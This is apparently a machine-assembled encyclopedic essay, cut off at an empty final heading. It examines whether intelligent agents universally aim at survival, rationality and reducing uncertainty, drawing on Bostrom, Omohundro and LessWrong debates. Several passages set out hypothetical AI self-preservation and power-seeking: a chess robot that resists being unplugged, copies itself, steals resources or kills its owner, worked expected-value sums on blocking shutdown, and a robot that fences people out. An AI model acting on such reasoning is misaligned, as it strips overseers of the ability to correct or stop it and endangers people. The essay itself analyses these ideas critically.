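# Handling Uncertainty as a Universal Principle for the Goals of Intelligent Agents

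## Goals, rationality and two kinds of uncertainty

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an intelligent agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Some writers hold that every agent, whatever its goals and environment, has reason to keep itself in existence, act rationally, and handle uncertainty competently. In the strongest version of this idea, handling uncertainty is a principle that governs what an agent aims at as well as how it pursues those aims.

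There is no standard statement of these three priorities as a set. Different authors defend different parts, with their own arguments and qualifiers, and much of the disagreement comes from what they mean by "goal", "rational" and "uncertainty".

### What an agent wants, and why

A final (or "terminal") goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful. Survival can be either kind of goal. Most humans value staying alive for itself. A coffee-fetching robot need not, but it would still have a reason to keep out of the way of a truck, because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were destroyed. If the coffee could arrive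 only if the robot were destroyed, the same reasoning would favour its destruction.

The robot also chooses repeatedly. After each action, its environment, meaning everything outside it that responds to its actions, returns an observation and in some models a reward. The robot then updates its beliefs about the situation and acts again. For example, it rolls towards the kerb, detects the truck with its camera, and waits. An action can therefore help an agent both by changing the world and by changing what the agent will know at its next choice. An agent that ceases to exist can make no later choices, and most arguments for self-preservation rest on this fact.

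### Choosing under risk

"Acting rationally" here usually means choosing well given one's own goals and beliefs, and the standard account of choosing well is expected utility theory. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the value of that outcome to the agent. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

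The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through an example in which a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

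The numbers represent both how she ranks the outcomes and how strongly she cares about them. Suppose the three values were 4, 2 and 8. The order is the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

Neither calculation involves judging what the walker wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and whose key issue is how to treat uncertainty. If that is right, two of the three priorities overlap heavily, because acting rationally in this minimal sense is largely a matter of handling uncertainty in a particular way. An agent certain of everything would need no probabilities and could simply choose the best available outcome.

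Handling uncertainty includes more than reducing it. Carrying an umbrella leaves the walker just as ignorant of the weather, but the weather no longer matters much. A forecast would reduce her uncertainty. In the first version of the case, a perfect forecast would let her take the umbrella only on wet days, for an average utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. This is 2 more than the best she can do without the forecast, and the difference is the forecast's value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. In formal models this value is never negative, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it is zero for any fact that would never change a decision. He adds that such models make idealising assumptions that often fail, for instance that other agents cannot see into the chooser's mind.

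Expected utility theory also has competitors. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are difficult to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The advice in "every agent has reason to act rationally" therefore depends on which theory of rationality is correct.

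### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the goal

Uncertainty about the world means not knowing which facts hold or what an action will lead to. One example, which *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. She knows what each choice would lead to in either case and how much she would like the result, so she is uncertain only about the state of the egg.

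Goal uncertainty means not knowing what one's own final goal is, will be or ought to be. A graduate choosing between a better-paid job and one with free evenings may know the salaries, the hours and the colleagues. Even if she could foresee perfectly how each life would go, she might still not know which she wants more. The definition includes future goals because goals can change. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they place no particular value on it yet.

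Bradley and Drechsler draw much the same line between empirical uncertainty, about what is the case, and normative uncertainty, about what is desirable. They point out that the second can remain after an agent has resolved all of the first. (They also describe a third sort, modal uncertainty, about what is possible at all, which afflicts a person who has not thought of every way things might turn out.)

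An agent can sometimes treat an unknown goal as one more unknown fact and reason as before. *A testable approach to AI value alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the goal of making paperclips, which is complete as it stands, with goals that describe some property of the world whose details the agent must discover. A doctor who wants her patient to be healthy has a goal of the second kind. She is certain that she wants health, and she can investigate what health requires in this patient.

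The graduate's case is harder to convert into empirical uncertainty. Bradley and Drechsler conclude that one cannot reduce the other kinds of uncertainty to this kind without making the uncertainty more severe, by which they mean that one has less to go on in reaching a precise judgement.

One source of the trouble is that utility has no natural unit, as the umbrella example shows. Suppose the walker does not know which of the two sets of values above is hers, and gives each an even chance. Taking the umbrella then averages (5 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4.5 and leaving it averages (4 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 4.2, so she should take it. But she can multiply every number in the second set by ten without changing what that set recommends. If she does, taking the umbrella averages 22.5 and leaving it averages 24, so she should now leave it, even though nothing about her or the weather has changed.

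An agent needs a common scale to average over possible goals, but expected utility theory does not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same obstacle to comparing different people's utilities. The walker can avoid this problem by learning the weather, since both sets of values then agree. But the graduate's two candidate goals rank the jobs in opposite orders, and learning more about the jobs will not settle which goal is hers.

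### Bostrom's two theses

Most later writers on universal priorities either build on or attack two claims in Bostrom's paper. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently, so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". For example, a superintelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand.

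The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. A philosopher can therefore believe that certain final goals are irrational and still accept the orthogonality thesis. The two views conflict only if high intelligence would prevent an agent from having those goals.

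The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that at least one possible agent exists for a given goal, but does not imply that every design can accommodate every goal. A stronger form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

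According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these convergent instrumental goals, though he introduces the thesis with the stronger phrase "almost any intelligent agent". The two theses are compatible, since agents with unrelated ends may still need the same means.

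Similar qualifiers recur when he comes to particular values:

- On survival, he argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it is still around. Even an agent with no intrinsic interest in survival would therefore care about it to some degree, "under a fairly wide range of conditions".
- On rationality, he grants that a clever bookmaker can drain money from anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent, by offering bets that each look favourable and together guarantee a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, has little to gain from ironing out every inconsistency.
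- On knowledge, he expects agents to value "many kinds of information", and allows that an agent with reliable advisers, or one for which learning is costly, may prefer to know less.

None of this amounts to a claim about every agent in every environment.

### How to read a universal claim

"Agents should reduce uncertainty" looks like a single proposition, but its meaning depends on at least three choices.

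One distinction is between claims about all agents and claims about most agents. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a discussion forum where much of this debate takes place, limits convergence claims to what holds by default or for most agents, and suggests 90% of possible utility functions as a rough threshold. It does so on the grounds that the space of possible minds is so large that a claim about all of them has many chances to be false.

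Another choice is between predicting behaviour and stating a norm of reason. Expected utility theory is used for both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two uses. The theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations, but that does not settle whether people ought to follow it. Convergence claims are predictions about which strategies goals tend to favour, and LessWrong says explicitly that they are not ethical claims.

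An observer must also decide whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end. Everyone aboard an aeroplane has a ticket, but the same entry observes that passengers buy tickets to get somewhere, not because they value buying tickets. An agent can likewise seek information without curiosity, because the facts are useful to it. Humans do have a separate drive of curiosity, which the entry attributes to natural selection and which other minds need not share.

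A claim about means also requires that the proposed strategy beat the alternatives, not just inaction. A $20,000 flight will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Learning may have alternatives of this kind. An agent can insure itself against its ignorance, as the walker does with her umbrella. It might also rearrange its surroundings so that there is less to find out, which the LessWrong post *Simplifying the environment* proposes as a convergent goal in its own right.

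| Reading | What "agents should reduce uncertainty" then means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | Every possible agent, in every environment, has reason to reduce uncertainty. | A single agent, in a single environment, with no such reason. |
| Most agents | A wide range of goals and situations gives agents such a reason. | Exceptions so common that no default is left. |
| Prediction | Intelligent agents will tend to seek information. | Intelligent agents that leave useful information alone. |
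| Norm | An agent that passes up a chance to learn makes a mistake, however common the mistake. | A case in which declining to learn is the better choice. |
| Means | An agent should reduce uncertainty as far as this serves its final goal, and no further. | Another strategy that serves most final goals better. |
| End | An agent should want less uncertainty for its own sake. | A reasonable final goal that has nothing to do with uncertainty. |

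The choice in each row is independent of the others. Bostrom's convergence thesis combines "most", "prediction" and "means". Its predecessor, Omohundro's (2008) account of AI "drives", combines roughly the same three. *The Basic AI Drives* defines these drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The strongest version of the uncertainty principle combines "all", "norm" and "end".

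The sentence also does not specify which uncertainty agents should reduce. The forum essay *Orthogonality Thesis is wrong* starts from an agent that does not know its own goal and concludes that it should prepare for any goal. A better weather forecast would neither strengthen nor weaken this argument, because it depends on uncertainty about the goal.

An argument for one reading may give no support to another. Showing that information helps most agents most of the time does not show that any agent ought to value it for itself. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis rules out the prediction that all sufficiently intelligent agents will come to share one final goal, such as Arbital's example of an AI that ends up pursuing only its own survival. But the thesis is compatible with a universal norm that some of those agents would ignore, however intelligent they are.

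## The view that almost any goal calls for the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro bases much of his case for universal drives on an imaginary chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards it only for beating good players. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, Omohundro (2009) predicted that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would do these things only because they lead to more chess.

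The argument works much the same for most goals other than chess. The view's two main proponents list different means that goals have in common. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, names efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Bostrom names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Omohundro treats rationality mainly as the condition that self-improving systems approach. Neither author lists handling uncertainty separately, so their case for it has to come from what they say about rational choice and useful information.

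### Survival

Omohundro's argument for self-protection is that the robot wins no more games if someone unplugs it. A future without games has very low utility by the robot's own standard, so an agent that chooses actions for their expected utility will favour actions that make such a future less likely.

Whether the robot should prevent its owner from unplugging it also depends on how many wins it would have to give up to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if it does not, and that there is a 10% chance its owner will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it can rule out the unplugging by giving up time worth 20 wins, it can expect 980, so it should. If prevention would take time worth 150 wins, it could expect only 850, so it should accept the risk.

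Suppose that protecting the plug again means 20 fewer wins, but the owner would replace the robot with a newer model that would win 1,200 games, and the robot's utility function counts wins by any machine. Doing nothing then gives an expected 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 1,020 wins, compared with 980 for protecting the plug. The robot should leave the plug alone, and would do even better to pull it out. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to leave the stronger one in control.

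The step from "a destroyed agent achieves nothing further" to "this agent has reason to survive" rests on several assumptions. The agent's goal must depend on what happens later, and the agent must be able to affect what happens. No successor can be ready to pursue the goal equally well. The agent must also foresee the consequences of its destruction, and protecting itself must help the goal more than it hinders it.

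The goal must also not heavily penalize the protective act. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that if the owner keeps trying to unplug the robot, the robot will have reason to kill the owner, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder. He proposes adding goals that do penalize such acts.

It is also unclear what has to survive. Bostrom notes that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving a particular machine may not matter much to them. He considers preserving final goals to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival, because a future agent with the same goals will work towards them whatever hardware it runs on. Omohundro likewise expects systems to protect themselves by making copies, but he adds that each copy will usually still try to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment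 to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

Goal preservation has exceptions too. *Minds making minds* (2011), a set of Omohundro's slides, states as a theorem that rational systems will not change their utility functions, but only on certain assumptions. The mind must lie outside its environment, utility must depend on the environment alone, self-modification must cost utility, and actions must be effective and have a cost. A real agent's mind is part of the world, however, and in his earlier talk Omohundro traced the exceptions to the fact that a utility function is stored somewhere physical. An agent might delete a part of it that takes up too much memory and will probably never matter. It might also add a taste for costly revenge and let a rival see the change, as a deterrent. (He credits this case to Carl Shulman.)

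Survival and goal preservation can also conflict. In one of Omohundro's examples, a defeated military system would rather be modified in a way that keeps some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. It accepts the change because this serves its present goals better than destruction would. An agent that treated survival as an end could accept any change that left some part of it in existence.

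### Acting rationally

The case for rationality starts from how inconsistent preferences can harm the agent that has them. Omohundro imagines someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. Someone who acted on these preferences would drive in circles, spending time and energy without ending up anywhere better by their own standards.

A money pump is a series of trades that lets someone else profit from such a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic whose dean has three contracts. She prefers the assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship at $5,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers the associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each offers more prestige for only slightly less money. The dean charges $20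 for each exchange.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Full professorship | $0 |
| 1 | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professorship | Full professorship | $60 |

She is back where she began with $60 less, and the dean can start again.

But if she knows his whole plan in advance, she can foil it. She can foresee that once she held the associate professorship, she would pay to get the full one back. Trade 2 would therefore lead to her original contract minus the fees, and she prefers the assistant professorship to that. So she stops after the first trade, with a job she prefers to her original one.

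Gustafsson replies with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean makes up to three offers and stops if she accepts one. He first offers to let her keep the full professorship for a $20 fee. If she declines, he offers to exchange it for the associate professorship, and if she declines again, for the assistant professorship. Both exchanges are free.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant professorship because she prefers it to the full one. At the middle offer, her real choice is therefore between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So at the opening offer she is really choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. She pays as long as $20 is too little to change her preference for the full professorship over the associate one. Yet she could have kept the full professorship without paying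 by refusing all three offers.

Paying was sensible given what she knew she would do next, so Gustafsson blames her preferences rather than her choice. If adding small sums to the options does not change those preferences, he can lengthen the series until she pays more than a million dollars.

An agent without circular preferences is still a long way from maximising expected utility. The rest of the case relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has four conditions, or axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets them out much as follows, where pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise:

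- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, the agent prefers X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X (or both, in which case it is indifferent).
- **Transitivity:** if the agent prefers X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it prefers X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any p between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
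- **Continuity:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some p between 0 and 1 makes pX + (1 − p)Z strictly better than Y, and some q between 0 and 1 makes qX + (1 − q)Z strictly worse than Y.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. This means one can assign a number u(o) to each outcome o so that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o). The agent need not calculate these sums, as long as it chooses as if it did.

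Money pumps, which show how an agent can be exploited, are used to argue for the theorem's axioms but are not part of the theorem itself. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference. An agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C violates transitivity without having such a cycle.

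Gustafsson offers money pumps for the first three axioms and "almost" one for Continuity. An example from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) shows the shortfall. An agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This may be a strange way to spend money, but each penny buys it a lower risk, and nobody can guarantee it a loss.

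Omohundro also argues that markets and natural selection push agents towards rationality, because competitors have an incentive to find and exploit irrational behaviour. These pressures correct only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could also remove weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and he expects it to do so where this doesn't take too many resources. At the limit, it would maximise expected utility, using probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

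### What money pumps leave open

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that calling something an expected utility maximiser may tell us nothing about what it does. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function perfectly, however it behaves.

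One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It has no goals in the ordinary sense, but it perfectly maximises a function that rewards twitching. If a technician unplugs it, we can define the function to reward lying still from then on, and the robot still maximises it perfectly. So the fact that some utility function fits an agent's behaviour does not by itself give the agent a reason to survive.

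The same trick can explain away a money pump. Bales considers an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may value a banana above an apple at the first moment, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. A reply under the LessWrong post *A confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that likes the whole history of going round in circles. Under orthodox decision theory, such an agent can be rational even if it pays each time it goes round.

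The best answer to Shah is that Omohundro assumes an artificial intelligence has goals and never tried to derive them from money pumps. As Shah notes, Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Shah also expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since such a function would have to be fairly simple.

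Bales suggests looking at "broadly-scoped" utility functions, such as one that awards a point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such functions plausibly do give an agent reason to survive and acquire resources. This restriction rescues the argument, but predicting an agent's means now requires knowing something about its goals as well as its intelligence.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will bother to make themselves unexploitable. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows about the agent's odd preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to exploit an agent can also lie to it, threaten it or use better information about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it from any of these.

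Making preferences consistent may take substantial effort, which the agent could have put into something more useful, such as understanding finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail.

The idea that agents will redesign themselves to be rational has another problem. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor without the cycle. It might do this by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the designer, who prefers C, would regard as paying to make things worse. So the designer's own preferences do not clearly favour removing the cycle in this way.

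Bales also offers some looser evidence. Company boards operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every member's preferences are transitive. Researchers have also found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because more intelligent agents draw finer distinctions, which makes it harder to keep all their preferences consistent. Bales does not consider these points decisive, and a board is a group of agents with different goals.

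Omohundro has a partial reply, because he already predicts that agents will remove irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. His driver also loses time and energy without any adversary, so some inconsistencies are worth fixing even when no one can exploit them. Bales leaves open the possibility that an AI might be easier to exploit than a human if other AIs could read its code. He accepts a weaker conclusion, that exploitation pushes agents towards approximating expected utility maximisers, particularly in situations they often meet and where the danger is real. That seems to me too strong a concession to call the argument a failure, but it means the argument supports only a pressure towards maximising expected utility, not the prediction that agents will become maximisers.

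Thornley's objection concerns Completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

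A trader could try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She starts with the egg and the dollar, exchanges them for the album, and then exchanges the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar through two trades that her preferences allowed but did not require. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. Under this policy she would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar she gave up.

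He argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. An agent can therefore avoid this kind of exploitation without maximising expected utility.

In the discussion under the essay, Shah gives a short proof that an agent with a price for every exchange must avoid cycles if nobody can pump it for money. He grants that the set-up assumes Completeness, and he and the essayist largely agree about the mathematics. Bales suspects that the money pump for Completeness succeeds for his purpose of modelling how an AI behaves, but he does not argue this in detail.

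For the three priorities, a better reply is that self-preservation does not require complete preferences. The collector would rather have either the egg or the album than neither, and if she is destroyed she gets neither. Her incomplete preferences would matter only if she had no preference between surviving and being destroyed. The case for survival therefore needs only one strict preference of the right kind, not all four axioms required for full expected utility maximisation.

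### Gathering information and simplifying the world

Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. Many kinds of information are useful for the same reason. In Omohundro's 2013 account, the chess robot would want money for chess books and tutors. More generally, he expects systems to explore for resources, improve their sensors, detect deception, and obtain information by trading, spying or breaking in.

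He also expects these agents to study themselves. A change to an agent's own code can affect everything it does afterwards, so a mistake that subtly altered its goals would be very bad by its present standards. Its designers may have left those goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, so the agent would have reason to work out exactly what they are before changing anything. This is a limited response to goal uncertainty, since the agent tries to find out which goals it already has rather than which goals it ought to have.

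Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be enormously valuable in one special situation, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. He thinks its value is more limited in other situations. Besides the agents that have good advisers or need many resources to learn, he mentions agents whose final goals include not knowing certain facts, and agents that benefit from ignorance when they make commitments or send signals to others. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility does not cover all of these cases.

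His most vivid example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. It needed to process complex information to find the rock, but has much less use for that ability once it has settled.

Another of his examples suggests the opposite. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could still use more knowledge after making them, because it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It could check repeatedly and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check would add less than the one before, but an expected utility maximiser would keep checking as long as no other action had higher expected utility. Even a very modest goal can therefore lead an agent to pursue certainty without limit, if doing so sacrifices nothing it values.

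Agents can make the world less surprising by learning about it, but Kaj Sotala's *Simplifying the environment* proposes that they may instead change their surroundings to make them more predictable in a way that suits their goals. Consider a warehouse robot that loses ten hours a month because people walk unpredictably through its aisles. A better model of how people walk might save six of those hours and take two to maintain, for a net gain of four. A barrier across the aisles might save nine and take one, for a net gain of eight, so the robot should put up the barrier if hours are all that matter.

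It would then face much less uncertainty without having learned anything about people, who would have to walk round. So a drive to handle uncertainty need not make an agent curious, and could give it a reason to restrict whatever it finds hard to predict.

This strategy works only if the agent has enough control over its environment and doesn't remove what its goal depends on. The chess robot could make its games more predictable by arranging to face weak opponents, but it gets its reward for beating good ones.

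### Means with exceptions

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. A superintelligence might likewise gather knowledge only as a means to its final goal, even if that goal is just to calculate the digits of pi.

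This affects how far others can rely on an agent's behaviour. Bostrom warns that if an agent cooperates only because cooperation currently produces more digits, it will stop when it expects some other course to produce more. Likewise, an agent that values learning and survival only as means has no reason to keep learning or stay alive once doing so no longer serves its goal.

Omohundro's wording is sometimes more sweeping than his argument. In the abstract of his 2008 paper, he attributes the drives to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", but he says only that "almost all systems" will protect their utility functions and mentions exceptional ones that will want to modify theirs. The LessWrong Wiki gives simpler exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible.

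Critics such as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow dispute how much convergence remains after allowing for such cases, and other researchers have built formal models to measure it. Bostrom himself says his examples may need significant qualification when an agent cannot rule out the existence of other powerful agents. Such an agent has to consider how the others might respond to its actions, and he says these strategic considerations are not yet fully understood.

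## The view that an agent unsure of its goal should prepare for every goal

In a series of LessWrong posts, a writer whom commenters call Donatas considers an agent that does not know its goal, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro ask which means would serve a goal the agent already has. Donatas concludes that any sufficiently intelligent agent would end up seeking power, whatever its designers wanted. If he is right, uncertainty about goals determines what agents pursue, and the orthogonality thesis is false.

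His argument, put together from *Orthogonality Thesis is wrong* and its sequels, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent may know of no goal that it has.
2. Knowing of no goal is different from knowing that there is none. The agent may have a goal it has not discovered, or acquire one later.
3. An agent that may have a goal ought to prepare for any goal.
4. Preparing for any goal means seeking power, because more power leaves more options open.
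5. An agent that does know of a goal cannot be certain that this goal will last, or that no more important goal exists. It is therefore in much the same position.
6. So every sufficiently intelligent agent will seek power and dismiss its other goals.

Premise 2 is sound, and Donatas supports it with everyday cases. A person is not safe merely because they know of no threats. Nobody has found aliens, but scientists keep looking. Health organisations recommend regular check-ups because people can be ill without knowing it. *AGI is impossible to control*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, similarly argues that an AI must find and eliminate threats because there may be some it does not know about.

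But people go for check-ups because they already want to be healthy. Kristijonas Cyras, replying to the Futurium post, calls the post's last step a non sequitur and compares it to Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't bring the coffee if it's dead. An agent with no goal, however, doesn't have the robot's reason to avoid threats, at least until someone gives it a goal.

### Whether ignorance can tell an agent what to do

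The most common objection in the threads is to premise 3. According to Hume's law, statements about what is do not by themselves entail statements about what ought to be done, so "I ought to prepare" does not follow from "I do not know my goal" alone. One commenter asks why the agent should care about preparing. Any answer invites another "why" until the agent reaches something it simply cares about, which is a goal.

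Under Hume's law, an argument for a norm needs a norm among its premises. One of Donatas's replies is that the law assumes there is no objective "ought", when nobody knows whether there is one. But the law is compatible with objective norms, and "there may be an objective norm" is a statement about what may be the case, not a norm that could serve as the premise.

He also says that the "ought" is inherent in the agent's situation, since the agent would have to know everything before it could conclude that it has no goal. In *Alignment is not intelligent*, which reproduces his debate with the chatbot Claude, he accepts that concern for one's future preferences is "goal like" but says that it arises from undeniable uncertainty about the future. That uncertainty explains what such an agent would be concerned about, but it doesn't explain why the agent would be concerned at all, since a thermostat's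 future is also uncertain and the thermostat isn't concerned about it.

When pressed, he asks his critics to prove that the agent does *not* care about its future. They don't need to, because his conclusion covers all intelligent agents and would be refuted by a single possible agent that is indifferent to its future goals. To defend the conclusion, he has to show that no such agent is possible.

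At the end of the debate, Claude concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false in its strongest form. This is weak evidence because, as a commenter points out, people can convince language models of many things if they push hard enough, though Donatas says he did not push. Earlier in the debate, Claude suggested that an agent could understand the argument but be built not to act on it. Donatas answered a similar suggestion, an agent with a limited planning horizon, by saying that its intelligence would be limited.

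That answer works for the planning horizon but is much less convincing for the agent that understands the argument and ignores it. Such an agent could be as good as any other at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Calling it unintelligent because it doesn't care about unknown goals would make Donatas's conclusion true by definition.

Another commenter notes that the orthogonality thesis does not cover intelligences without goals. So even if a goalless agent would seek power, that would not refute the thesis unless premise 5 extends the argument to agents with goals. Donatas says that an agent that knows its goal should pursue it, and that an agent that knows it has no goal may do anything. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that no agent can be sure of its goal.

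### Goals that may change

One reason for doubt is that goals can change. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, Donatas imagines a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to produce cups. It knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to producing paperclips, and its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. He thinks it should start the factory now, because intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent knows which outcomes it will soon desire.

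A commenter on another version of the puzzle answers that the agent wouldn't care when it started the factory, because every starting time yields the same number of cups. If the agent is programmed to choose the option with the most cups and break ties at random, it will choose a time at random, and the coming change makes no difference to the calculation.

Another reply treats the agent as having one unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". That agent should start the factory early enough for it to be ready by then. The puzzle seems hard because it does not specify which of these agents it describes. Once the agent is specified, neither answer requires intelligence and final goals to conflict.

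Human examples can mislead here because humans usually care about their own future satisfaction. Someone who hates chocolate but will love it tomorrow has reason to buy some today, because they want to enjoy tomorrow too. The same commenter contrasts this with a kind person who has a 1% chance of turning into a violent psychopath. That person would avoid collecting information about their friends' weaknesses, even if it might become useful, and would tell their friends to be suspicious of them later.

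Donatas replies that it would be reasonable to try to stop oneself but also to order torture equipment in case that failed. I find this very hard to accept, and it shows that premise 5 requires the kind person to help a future self do things that they now want to prevent. An agent that wants only paperclips and expects to become a stamp-maker at midnight has reason to make as many paperclips as it can before then, and perhaps to destroy itself so that its successor can't turn them into stamps.

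Donatas's better examples involve options that add little or no burden. A traveller who can check a bag for free might as well do so, even if she has no use for it yet. A wanderer who finds a small, mysterious object might put it in his backpack, because learning what it does could be worth the trouble of carrying it. Donatas suggests that agents should sort things into valuable, not valuable and unknown, and he sees no reason to apply this only to means.

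There is a reason, though. If the object turns out to be a compass, the wanderer has learned how to make the journey he already wanted to make, but if he wakes up wanting to collect compasses, he has a new goal that his old one gave him no reason to prepare for. The free bag is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that cares only about cups may start a paperclip factory if doing so doesn't reduce the number of cups, but it has no reason to. If the factory would mean even one fewer cup, the agent has a reason not to start it.

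### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

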